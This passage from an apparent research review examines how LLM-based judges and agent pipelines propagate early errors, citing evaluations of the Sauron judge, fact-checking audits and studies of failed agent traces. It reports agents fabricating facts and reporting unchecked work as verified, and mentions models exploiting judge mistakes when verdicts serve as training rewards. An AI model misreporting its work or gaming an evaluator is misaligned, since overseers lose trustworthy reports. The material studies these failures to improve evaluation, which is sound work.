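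A finding can match its source even when the investigator chose the wrong source. Suppose Sauron judged the program in the running example and its investigator opened the backup loader. The verifier would accept "The function in the backup file is empty" because it is true, but might reject "The program's loader is empty" because it goes beyond what the file shows. The finalizer might also notice that a finding about a backup doesn't settle the requirement. However, Sanayei and colleagues leave the choice of source to the investigator, and neither the verifier nor the finalizer searches for a better one.

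If the finding passed, other criteria in the group could cite it as checked evidence, which might make the mistake more persuasive than it would be in an ordinary note. However, the store would keep the path to the backup folder, which the note in the running example omitted.

### Sauron's accuracy and remaining errors

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded tasks performed by a personal assistant, using 2,586 criteria that people had graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, and cost 23% less. Sauron also scored higher than Gandalf with the other seven models tested. Part of its lead probably comes from access to evidence, because only Sauron could search the assistant's trace in this comparison. The lead was 0.07 on criteria about how the assistant worked and 0.03 on criteria about the outcome.

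A second test used 637 pairs of recordings. In each pair, one recording contained a planted fault, such as a missing value that a tool had reported saving, and the other was clean. Sauron gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty recordings and a false alarm on 2% of the clean ones. When the researchers gave Gandalf the full trace, the rates were 74% and 7%, so access to the trace doesn't explain the whole difference.

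These faults were in the work being judged, not in Sauron's own findings. Each recording also had only one criterion, so a mistake about one criterion could not affect another. The test shows that Sauron is hard to fool with a false report of success, but it does not show that Sauron recovers from its own early errors.

Planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Sauron had to identify which of 21 error types occurred in 117 recordings of real agent failures from another dataset. It scored a weighted F1 of 0.53 out of 1, ahead of Gandalf's 0.46.

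The researchers reviewed all 65 of Sauron's disagreements with the human graders in the first test. In 48, Sauron read the criterion more strictly than the graders did. For instance, it marked a criterion about a billing date "not met" because the report gave the day and month but not the year. In 62 of the 65, the disagreement was about what the criterion meant, not what the evidence showed.

Checking evidence can't correct such a reading. If an investigator decides early in a session that dates need a year, it may apply that rule to every later criterion about dates. The paper doesn't report whether these disagreements clustered within sessions, which would help show whether this happens.

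### What happened when parts were removed

Sanayei and colleagues ran their component tests on 860 verdicts, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model. The full system had an F1 of 0.96.

| Change to Sauron | Change in F1 | Cost relative to full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the judged agent's trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace in context, without trace searches | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No checking of findings against sources | −0.03 | 0.60 |
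| No model check of interpretive findings | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No software check of exact findings | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| One session per criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Access to the trace mattered most. Checking findings made a smaller but useful difference, and the benefit came from findings that needed interpretation. When the researchers turned off the software checks, the model handled exact findings about as well. The version without checks was 40% cheaper, so a developer has to decide whether the extra 0.03 is worth the cost. The gain may be worth more when the verdicts serve as training rewards, since the model being trained could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

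Without the checks, a false finding can produce a wrong verdict on its own criterion and on any other criterion that reuses it. The test doesn't separate these two effects, so the drop of 0.03 isn't a measure of error propagation.

The last row is the closest to a test of reuse. Giving each criterion its own session prevented the investigator from carrying anything over. This cost 63% more, and F1 fell by 0.01 even though the separate sessions allowed more turns per criterion. An investigator with one criterion could take up to 28 turns, while an investigator with 12 had 60 turns for all of them, or five each.

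This result can't rule out a small benefit from separate sessions. Only 506 of the 860 verdicts could change, because the other 354 came from recordings with just one criterion, which were already separate. About 2.5% of verdicts were wrong in Sauron's main test, and at that rate the 506 would include about 13 errors. Even if half of those came from earlier mistakes, separate sessions would prevent only six or seven, and ordinary variation between runs could hide an improvement that small.

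Sauron's accuracy may be why sharing looks harmless. The judge in the memory test disagreed with people on about 10% of requirements, so it had roughly four times as many wrong verdicts to pass on as Sauron did. Both results could be right if sharing is harmful only when the judge is less accurate.

### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

The two component tests suggest, but may not establish, that a judge should reuse evidence but not verdicts. There are good reasons to expect this. A later step can recheck a finding that comes with its source, but not the word "met" on its own. Evidence about one criterion also leaves the judge free to reach a different verdict on the next, as in the Chase example. And the false expert review that Brown and colleagues gave their judges was essentially a shared verdict, and the judges often followed it even when they had gathered correct evidence against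 it.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts of earlier cases separately from their recorded outcomes. Both influenced the model's decision on a new case, in opposite directions. These models made approval decisions and did not investigate anyone's work, but the result suggests that removing verdicts from a judge's notes may not remove the influence of the evidence it saw earlier.

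Earlier verdicts can also be useful when requirements are linked. If the loader really is broken, the training script can't have trained on the photographs, so a judge that remembers the broken loader has a reason to look more closely at a script that appears to work. A judge without memory has to discover the problem again. The judge probably needs the reason for the earlier verdict and the file that supports it, as well as the verdict itself.

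The component tests don't show which of these effects is stronger. Zhuge and colleagues added a memory of past judgments but did not test replacing it with a memory of checked evidence. Sauron shares earlier verdicts as well as evidence, because its investigator records each verdict and then continues in the same session, where the earlier verdicts remain in view. The investigator's instructions include the warning that "one criterion being satisfied never implies its neighbor is", but Sanayei and colleagues did not test whether it follows them.

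Running Sauron with and without checks, in both shared and separate sessions, would better test whether unchecked findings spread errors. If they do, removing the checks should do more damage in shared sessions than in separate ones. Sanayei and colleagues removed the checks and separated the sessions, but not in the same test. To isolate the effect of earlier verdicts, they would also need to remove those verdicts from the investigator's context while leaving the evidence in place.

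## Stage-by-stage audits of fact-checking pipelines

Component tests show how much one part of a judge matters on average, but not where a particular verdict went wrong. Researchers can find the error with a stage audit, saving every intermediate output and looking for the first one that lacks something the right verdict needs. Fact-checking research offers a detailed recent example. Like an agent-style judge, a fact-checking pipeline gathers evidence in several steps and then gives a verdict, though it judges a single claim instead of a piece of work.

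### Following the evidence from store to verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) audits a pipeline on 293 claims from three datasets: FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia), FEVER 2.0 (similar claims written to make fact-checking systems fail) and AVeriTeC (real-world claims checked against the web). Most claims had a reference label of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and annotators had marked the evidence that settled them.

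The pipeline searches a store of passages and gives a packet of up to eight results to a judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. The judge returns a verdict, its reasoning, and a stance for each passage, which is whether the passage supports or refutes the claim. Validation rules then check this reply and may replace the verdict with "not enough information". Because the judge model only reads a fixed packet, the pipeline as a whole more closely resembles an agent-style judge than the model does.

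Pavlíček and colleagues checked for the annotated evidence in the store, the search results and the packet, then compared the judge's verdict with the final one. One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity.

| Stage | Product | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and selection | A sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly those contributions | Yes |
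| Judge's reasoning | The claim is refuted | Yes |
| Judge's stance on the passage | Refutes | Yes |
| Judge's verdict | Supported | No |
| Validation | No passage supports the claim, so "not enough information" | No |

The search had found the right sentence, although the final answer suggests that the search failed. The validation rule detected the contradiction but could only abstain. Taking the verdict from the judge's stance would have given the right answer here and in the four other such cases.

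### Evidence that arrived and verdicts that were still wrong

Pavlíček and colleagues first used small stores built from the annotators' evidence to isolate the errors that occur after the search. The FEVER store held 46 passages. A single search put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The pipeline still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, including 56 for which the packet contained the complete evidence.

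In the largest group of errors, the pipeline labeled 34 claims "not enough information" when their reference labels were "supported" or "refuted". The packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge itself abstained on 15, and the validation rules replaced its verdict on the other 18.

The judge often abstained because the evidence lacked an explicit statement, where the annotators had accepted an inference. For example, it did not conclude that a film wasn't horror from evidence that the film was science fiction. It also did not treat a claim's origin on a satirical website as a refutation. The AI model Claude proposed these explanations and no one independently validated them, but the count of 15 comes from the saved replies. Some of these abstentions are defensible, and more searching would probably not change them.

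### Safeguards that overturn correct verdicts

The pipeline has four validation rules:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage to which the judge gave the same stance with enough confidence.
- A verdict of "supported" needs the judge to report that the evidence covers the whole claim.
- Passages with opposite stances require a verdict of "conflicting evidence", and that verdict requires such passages.
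- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the evidence establishes who said what and when.

The table shows what happened to the 24 verdicts that the rules replaced. The coverage rule replaced none.

| Rule | Right verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching stance | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Conflicting evidence | 0 | 3 | 2 |
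| Reporting words | 7 | 1 | 2 |

On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Most of the harm came from the reporting-word rule, which uses a crude word list as its trigger. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered the rule because "states" was mistaken for a verb. A better trigger would avoid that mistake, but a developer with no record of the verdict before validation would see only that the judge seemed to abstain too often.

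Only 10 of the 18 replaced verdicts in the previous group had been right, so turning the rules off would not have corrected all 18 cases. Of the other eight verdicts, five followed the Labor Day pattern and three were wrong in other ways.

The rules also let small bookkeeping errors change the final verdict. In two cases, the judge correctly found that two passages together supported a claim. But it had marked each passage as only partial support, so neither satisfied the matching-stance rule, and the pipeline discarded the correct verdict. This is the loss from false alarms in the recheck formula, and it is worse here because the rules act on every alarm and can only replace a verdict with an abstention.

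The problem also occurs with other models. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten judge models of up to 122 billion parameters, including the original one, using an earlier prompt and leaving out the reporting-word rule. In total, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. The net effect for each model ranged from a gain of 4 correct verdicts to a loss of 15, depending on how reliably the model filled in the fields that the rules inspect. In 27 cases, spread across eight of the models, a judge's verdict contradicted every stance it had given with confidence. The stances were right in 19 of those cases.

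All ten judges also abstained on some of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted. The number of abstentions ranged from 17 for the original model to 82 for another, and the largest model abstained on 28. The researchers did not check whether these packets held the complete evidence, so some abstentions may have been justified.

### When the evidence is hard to find

The second half of the audit used full stores of about 21 million Wikipedia passages and 55 million passages from archived web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried three procedures that search more than once. An "adaptive gate" prompts the model to judge whether the packet is sufficient and searches again if it isn't. A "question ledger" generates up to three questions and follows up on those still open. A tool agent chooses its own searches and decides which passages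 to read.

| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search, small store | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% | About 1 |
| Single search, full store | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | About 1 |
| Adaptive gate, full store | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger, full store | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% | About 4.6 |
| Tool agent, full store | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% | 7.7–10.9 |

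None of them recovered the loss. Their accuracy differed from that of a single search by about as much as two runs of the same search differed from each other, which was 2 to 5 points. In the small stores, 22 verdicts switched between right and wrong with the gate and the ledger, but in 21 of those cases the judge had received the same request as before. In a later run with less random variation, the gate improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the tool agent scored 1.5 points below a single search (95% interval −5.2 to +2.1).

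The tool agent found the complete evidence for 48 FEVER claims but passed it to the judge for only 43. A single search gave the judge the complete evidence for 54.

On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the lost accuracy came from those labelled "not enough information". The pipeline got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small stores and 14 with the full ones. With more passages on the subject, the judge usually gave a firm verdict instead of abstaining. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence justified those verdicts.

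### Locating a loss and proving its cause

Using a single search of the full stores, the pipeline made 90 errors on claims that had annotated evidence. In 37 cases part of that evidence was missing from the store, in 28 the search missed it, and in 3 the pipeline dropped it while choosing the packet. Two other results give reason to doubt that missing evidence caused these 68 errors. A plain keyword search delivered complete evidence for 11 fewer FEVER claims than the standard search, yet accuracy was slightly higher with it (66% against 62%). And when the AVeriTeC store lacked at least one page the annotators had cited, the pipeline still got 23 of 60 claims right.

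An audit can rule out a cause more easily than it can prove one. If the evidence was in the packet, a failed search can't explain the error. If it was absent, the search still may not be to blame, because other passages can settle a claim and the judge might have misread the missing one anyway. To show that the absence mattered, researchers would have to add the missing passage, run the judge again, and compare the result with a repeat run that lacked it. They would need the same kind of test to show that an early mistake in a judge's trace caused the final error.

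The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the pipeline, so the accuracy figures may not hold for new material.

### Two designs that block an early error

Pavlíček and colleagues tested another search procedure, the dependency controller, built for questions that depend on each other. For the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France", its first query is "Who founded Acme?" The model must answer with a quotation from a source, and the program checks that the source contains the quotation. If it does, the answer, say "Mira", goes into the next query, "Where was Mira born?"

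This prevents an unsupported guess from sending every later search after the wrong person. But like Sauron's verifier, the check only tests whether an answer matches its source, so it doesn't help if the quotation is genuine but about a different company called Acme.

With the small stores, the dependency controller used 8 to 10 model calls per claim but scored 14 to 23 points below a single search. Much of the trouble was with the form of the model's output. In 154 of 879 tasks, the plan, an answer or a quotation did not meet the controller's requirements, and the researchers counted the task as failed even though the judge had still returned a verdict. A more capable model might meet the requirements more often, and a less strict design could use the judge's verdict when they are not met.

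The other design limits the judge's input. With the gate, the ledger and the tool agent, the judge receives only the original claim and source passages, not the intermediate answers that guided the search. A false intermediate answer therefore can't directly influence how the judge reads the passages, the way the false note about the loader did in the running example. It can still influence which passages the judge receives.

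A judge that doesn't see the intermediate answers has to repeat the reasoning and may lack a passage it needs. After each search, the pipeline chooses passages again by comparing them with the original claim. A passage saying that Mira's birthplace, Alder, is a city in France has little in common with a claim about the founder of Acme, so the pipeline may drop it. The dependency controller keeps such passages together, but it also shows the judge its chain of answers, so early errors can again reach the judge directly. Pavlíček and colleagues did not compare judges with and without access to intermediate answers, so the benefit of withholding them is still unmeasured.

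### Errors made when a text is split into claims

Many fact-checkers first split a text into short claims, then check each one separately. Agent-style judges do something similar when they turn a task into criteria. A mistake in this first step can cause the upstream lock-in described earlier.

Splitting can remove context that a claim needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example in which a sentence describes John Smith's support for government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and call the claim false, although the original sentence was true.

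Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often added context changes the verdict on an extracted claim by checking each claim twice, once as it stood and once with as much context as possible. For 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine, the evidence supported one version but not the other. Some of these differences may be due to the search, since evidence was retrieved separately for each version.

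Splitting can also leave out details. VeriScore covered 56% of the checkable details in the source sentences, while Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, covered 88%.

Other splitting errors seem to do little harm. In tests of *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers found problems in 11 of 120 splits, most of them minor. They corrected these by hand and reran the rest of the pipeline. Scores changed by an average of 0.07 for those 11 and 0.006 across all 120. The rerun tests the effect of removing the errors, which locating them alone does not do.

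Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied how wrong verdicts on the parts of a claim affect the final verdict. They split Twitter rumours into parts and asked a model, Qwen3-14B, for a verdict on each whole rumour. The model saw human labels for the parts, its own predicted labels, or no labels. It also saw either each part's evidence next to that part or all the evidence repeated after every part. The table shows the F1 scores for the final verdicts.

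| Labels for the parts | Evidence matched to each part | All evidence repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| No labels | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Predicted labels | 0.60 | 0.43 |

Predicted labels, though many were wrong, gave better results than no labels when the evidence was matched, but much worse results when it was repeated. A plausible reason is that the model could check a doubtful label against a short relevant passage, but not against a long block of text. If so, judges have another reason to store evidence alongside their verdicts. The runs with predicted labels seem to have used fewer claims than the others, so the comparison within the bottom row is more reliable than those down the columns.

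Akhter and colleagues also conclude that abstaining on a part spreads less error than labelling it wrongly. They base this on a second labelling model, which was less accurate than Qwen on the parts but abstained on 35% of them, compared with 16% for Qwen. The final verdicts were about as good with either model's labels. The idea is reasonable, but with matched evidence the second model's results varied so much between runs that they offer little support for it.

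Whether to split claims at all is an open question. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, noted that some studies report gains and others losses. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, at two to four times the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions drew the model's reasoning toward side issues.

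Checking a claim without splitting it into parts can also cause errors. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh evidence against the third, so that a model accepts the whole claim. Checking the third part separately exposes the fault. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same tendency to accept unsplit claims on partial evidence.

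*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) gives the clearest description of an early splitting error that spreads. It tests systems that search for the original footage behind misleading videos. If a system starts with the wrong number of source videos, or picks the wrong one as the most important, it searches in the wrong place from then on. Rewriting the query doesn't always help, because successive queries can stay close to the same wrong idea. The most common failure came later, though, when systems had found the right source but misidentified what had been altered.

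### Verdicts on condensed traces

An intermediate product can be accurate and still leave out what the judge needs. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, tested this by having seven models judge recorded agent traces in full and then with some steps hidden. The researchers hid a block of tool calls behind a single larger action, hid work as if another agent had done it, or replaced the early history with a marker. The agent's actions and the correct verdict stayed the same.

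Of the verdicts that were right on the full trace, 31.0% were lost when a larger action hid the tool calls, 30.9% when the work appeared to be delegated, and 20.3% when the early history was missing. The proportion of lost verdicts that were wrong, rather than not given at all, depended on the judging method. The table shows the results for hidden tool calls.

| Method | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
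|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Decide first whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Request one hidden block if needed | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Review the earlier verdict without new evidence | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Only the third method resembles an agent-style judge, because it can fetch more evidence. When evidence is missing, abstaining may be the best available answer, so the direct method's low total is misleading. On two of the four datasets, across all three ways of hiding steps, direct judging accepted 41.3% of the bad work it had correctly rejected when given the full trace.

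These rates overstate the effect of the missing evidence because they count correct verdicts that were lost but not wrong verdicts that became correct. In a smaller test with two models and two datasets, asking again with the same hidden steps recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts.

Reviewing the verdict without new evidence did more harm than good. The review repaired 8.7% of verdicts that were wrong or missing and spoiled 28.5% of those that were right. At those rates, it would repair more verdicts than it spoiled only if more than about 77% of the original verdicts were wrong or missing.

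Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In the smaller test, restoring only the action and tool names recovered 34% to 54%, while restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. An agent-style judge that condenses its own notes could face a similar loss, although a real summary would keep more than a marker does and could also introduce false statements.

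## Studies of recorded agent failures

Researchers have read the traces of ordinary runs to find out which errors agents make on their own. They found that errors usually begin early, and that failed runs often contain evidence against these errors but agents rarely use it. Nearly all of these agents were doing tasks rather than judging other agents' work. Several of the studies include only failed runs, so they can't show how often agents correct an error and go on to succeed.

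### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues propose the three-state model of recovery in a paper that is mainly a study of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Eighty-eight of the runs come from Who&When, a corpus of 184 failed attempts to answer research questions that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Magentic-One, a team in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents, made 58 of the 184 attempts. For the other 126, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team for each question.

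Three human experts read the Who&When logs and marked the decisive error in each, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

Wang and colleagues had the AI model Claude read each trace in full and complete a 38-field record, following a written protocol of about four pages. The most important field is the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure. Claude had to cite a particular step or line for each origin so that a reader could check it.

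No human annotated the same runs under this protocol, but the experts' labels allow a partial check. The step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the decisive error the experts labeled in 52 of the 88 Who&When runs. It was earlier than the decisive error in 37 runs, by a median of 3 steps, and later in 11. An earlier origin doesn't necessarily mean that Claude and the experts disagreed, because a false assumption can enter a plan well before an agent acts on it.

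In the Who&When runs, failures originated a median of 18% of the way through the run and became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, in one case 126. Across all 95 runs, the most common origin was a wrong decision made with adequate information (42%), followed by fabrication (26%), in which an agent asserted something it had never observed. Misread or dropped observations, like the judge's mistake about the loader in the running example, accounted for 11%.

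Failures became visible a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation, compared with 5 after a fabrication and 6 after a wrong decision. Wang and colleagues suggest that a team usually accepts and reports a fabricated fact within a few turns, but carries a misreading further. The type of team could also explain the gap. Of the 25 fabrications, 23 occurred in CaptainAgent runs, which had a median length of 9 steps, compared with 33 for Magentic-One, so those errors had fewer steps in which to spread. The sample included only ten misread observations, too few to establish that misreadings last longer, but the idea is worth testing on judges.

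### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trace contradicted the error before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had that evidence in its input but did not act on it. Usually the agent never mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

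An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, and the same problem returned in another form.

No origin fault was fully repaired because the protocol counts a fault as the origin only if its consequences reach the final failure. This rule excludes repaired faults such as those in most of the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin after the experts' decisive error. In those runs, the agents had repaired the error that the experts marked, and a different one caused the failure.

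The 88% figure has a similar bias. Agents that act on contrary evidence are more likely to succeed, and a sample of failures leaves out their successes.

### Five origins of a wrong check

The result most relevant to judges concerns 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" because an agent checked the work and wrongly approved it. The table lists the five kinds of origin for these runs, with the number of runs for each and invented examples based on the photograph-sorting program.

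| Origin | Runs | Example of a wrong approval | What the checker should have examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The team tests the program on the photographs it trained on, and the checker repeats that test | Whether the test was suitable |
| Fabrication | 16 | An agent reports 91% accuracy without running the program, and the checker finds the figure plausible | Where the figure came from |
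| Corrupted handoff | 6 | A manager asks the team to sort by date instead of by subject, and the checker confirms the dates | The user's original request |
| Misread observation | 4 | An agent mistakes a passed self-test for a full training run, and the checker accepts its summary | The tool's output |
| Defective brief | 2 | The brief names the wrong folder of photographs, and the checker confirms that the program uses it | Whether the brief matches the user's aim |

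Asking a judge to "verify more carefully" would help with few of these failures. In the handoff example, the checker could test the program perfectly and still approve the wrong program. Running the program again would show that the reported accuracy was fabricated, but not that the test was unsuitable.

Wang and colleagues also recorded which safeguards could have caught each fault. An independent judge that read the neglected evidence would have caught 70 of the 95, and checking beliefs against the environment would have caught 41. These are Claude's judgments from reading the traces, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The safeguards may well catch fewer faults in practice, because most of the agents that failed to act on contrary evidence already had it in their input, and a judge could fail to use it too.

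The estimate that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs is also a judgment, not a trial of rollback.

### Runs that succeeded after a mistake

Two larger studies include successful runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 traces of agents that repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of those runs. In 38.5%, language models reviewing the traces found no sign that the agent ever noticed its mistake.

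Noticing a mistake did not ensure that an agent recovered from it. Software agents overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning in 76% of cases but solved 72% of the tasks. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback, because a failing software test exposes a mistake that the agent missed and a passing test confirms the repair. They describe the comparison as directional, and the tasks probably also differ in difficulty.

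If feedback does explain the difference, it is bad news for judges, because no test fails when a judge wrongly writes "not met".

Rahman and colleagues also measured how often a step was wrong after a correct step and after a wrong one.

| Task | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal work | 5.3% | 58.1% |

They interpret the jump as errors spreading, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce it. The software figures would be the same if 12% of runs had a 40% chance of error at every step and the others never went wrong. In that case, though, more than 90% of first errors would occur within the first five steps, and Rahman and colleagues found them at a wide range of positions. Differences between runs are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Errors seem to cluster within a run, either because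 one leads to another or because some parts of a task are harder than others.

About 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, so the figures on first mistakes exclude them. A judge could fail in the same way by reading several criteria a little too leniently. The last step of a trace is a poor place to look for errors, since annotators labelled it correct in 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs.

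### How long an error stays hidden

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked more closely at timing, using 1,184 failed and 610 successful traces of coding agents in a terminal. In each failed run, they marked three points:

- the decisive error, at a median of step 7
- the point after which the agent never got back on course, at about step 12
- the first visible sign of trouble, at about step 16

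The median failed run had 27 steps. Within a run, agents had a median of one step to recover, and in 44% of runs they had at least three. That median is lower than the roughly five steps suggested by the gap between the first two medians.

One agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the project. A judge that looked for a loader in the wrong folder might never get such an error. It would find none and record the requirement as not met.

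Unchecked assumptions about the task or environment caused 30.7% of decisive errors, more than any other cause. Neglecting a stated requirement caused 14.9%, and misreading output caused 4.4%. Zhao, Li and colleagues conclude that agents more often misuse information they have than lack the ability to do the task.

The second point on the timeline is known only in hindsight. It marks the step after which the agent didn't recover, though recovery may still have been possible.

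### What a sample of failures leaves out

In 71% of the successful runs in this study (about 433), the agent had recovered from at least one error. A sample of only failed runs can be misleading because it leaves these runs out. Together with the 1,184 failed runs, these runs imply that about 27% of runs with an error ended in success. This figure is rough because the errors in successful runs may have been milder.

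Visible error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. When signals appeared, agents responded to them in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. A study of failures alone would therefore find a response rate of 37%, compared with about 56% for both groups combined.

Some of the gap between 37% and 92% arises because failed runs had fewer steps in which to respond to signals. Zhao, Li and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery became impossible, so a failed run had until about step 12 to respond, while a successful run had its whole length. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that responding to signals makes runs succeed.

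Looking for early errors only in a judge's wrong verdicts would be a mistake, because many correct verdicts may also follow an early false finding that the judge later corrected. To measure how often a judge recovers, a developer has to examine both correct and wrong verdicts.

### Separating root errors from inherited ones

When several steps in a trace are wrong, a developer needs to know which one to fix. *AgentEval*, a system by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), addresses this with a dependency graph. Each step is a node, and arrows connect it to its "parents", the earlier steps whose output it used. The language model GPT-4o gives each step a score $q$ from 1 to 5, and each type of step has a pass mark $\theta$. The rule is then:

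$$\text{step } i \text{ is a root error if } q_i < \theta_i \text{ and } q_j \ge \theta_j \text{ for every parent } j.$$

If a failing step has a failing parent, the system classifies the step's error as inherited. If several parents fail, it attributes the error to the one with the lowest score.

Suppose a developer applied this to the judge's trace in the running example. The false note about the loader has no failing parent, so it is a root error. The false findings about the training and the results relied on that note, so they are inherited errors. The developer would know to fix how the judge chooses which file to open.

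Guo, Wu and Yiu tested the system on agents that handled customer service, data analysis and document processing. They compared its choice of root error with the human annotators' choice in 150 cases. They also tested it on outside benchmarks without adapting its categories or scoring guides.

| Test | Root errors correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Original tasks, with the graph | 72% |
| Original tasks, without the graph | 38% |
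| Outside test: retail service | 61% |
| Outside test: airline service | 55% |
| Outside test: code editing | 52% |

Human annotators agreed with each other on the root error in 81% of cases, so 72% is close to the best one could expect. The graph also helped the system find failing steps, raising the share it caught from 67% to 89%.

These traces averaged only four to six steps. A third of the wrong attributions occurred when the root cause was at least three steps upstream, and 41% occurred when separate failures converged at one step. A judge that checks 20 linked requirements would create more of both situations, so attribution would probably be less accurate.

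Guo, Wu and Yiu report that 63% of failing steps inherited their error. The rule for identifying inherited errors can be wrong in either direction. If the judge misread the results file for a reason unrelated to the loader, the rule would still classify that error as inherited, because the judge had used an earlier step that failed. If the false note about the loader scored just above the pass mark, the rule would wrongly classify the next failure as a root error.

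A more direct test replaced the supposed root error with a correct output in 30 failing traces, and scores for later steps improved in 26 of them. Guo, Wu and Yiu point out that this result does not separate real improvement in the later work from more generous scoring by GPT-4o in a better context.

### How reliable the labels are

All these studies depend on someone deciding where an error began, and people often disagree about it. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 computer science students annotate failed traces that averaged 156 steps. When two students labelled the same trace, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of cases, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts later settled the disagreements.

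The annotators in the two larger studies agreed much more often. Rahman and colleagues report 0.73 for the position of the first mistake, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their traces were much shorter, at about 30 steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues report 0.78 to 0.94, but their annotators all started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which could have made their answers more similar. Medians such as "step 7" or "18% of the run" are therefore best read as "early", especially for long traces.

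One trace from *LongRCA Bench* shows why the original error can be hard to find. A travel-planning agent recorded the price of a room for one night as the price for two. Later checks found and corrected a separate mistake in the food budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Someone reading the trace would see that the checks had corrected one error and might not suspect the lodging total.

Failure labels assigned by language models are also open to doubt. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a model to sort the failures from a collection of more than 3,100 traces into seven categories, including "history error accumulation". In one example, an agent builds a table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis reuses the inflated numbers. The study concludes that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks.

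The researchers compared the model's labels with one person's on 40 traces and found agreement of 0.84. Two people who labelled a set of 40 traces had an agreement of only 0.61, so closely matching one person doesn't show that the labels are right. A trace can also belong to several categories. The study provides useful examples of how errors accumulate, but it can't show what share of failures an early error caused.

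A good score on an error-finding test isn't enough to validate such labels either. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that saw only the words of one turn at a time, so it could not compare steps. It located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted errors apparently left recognisable traces in the wording. Most of the natural failures came from a different type of task, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a developer who chose a tool for its success with planted errors could get one that misses most real ones.

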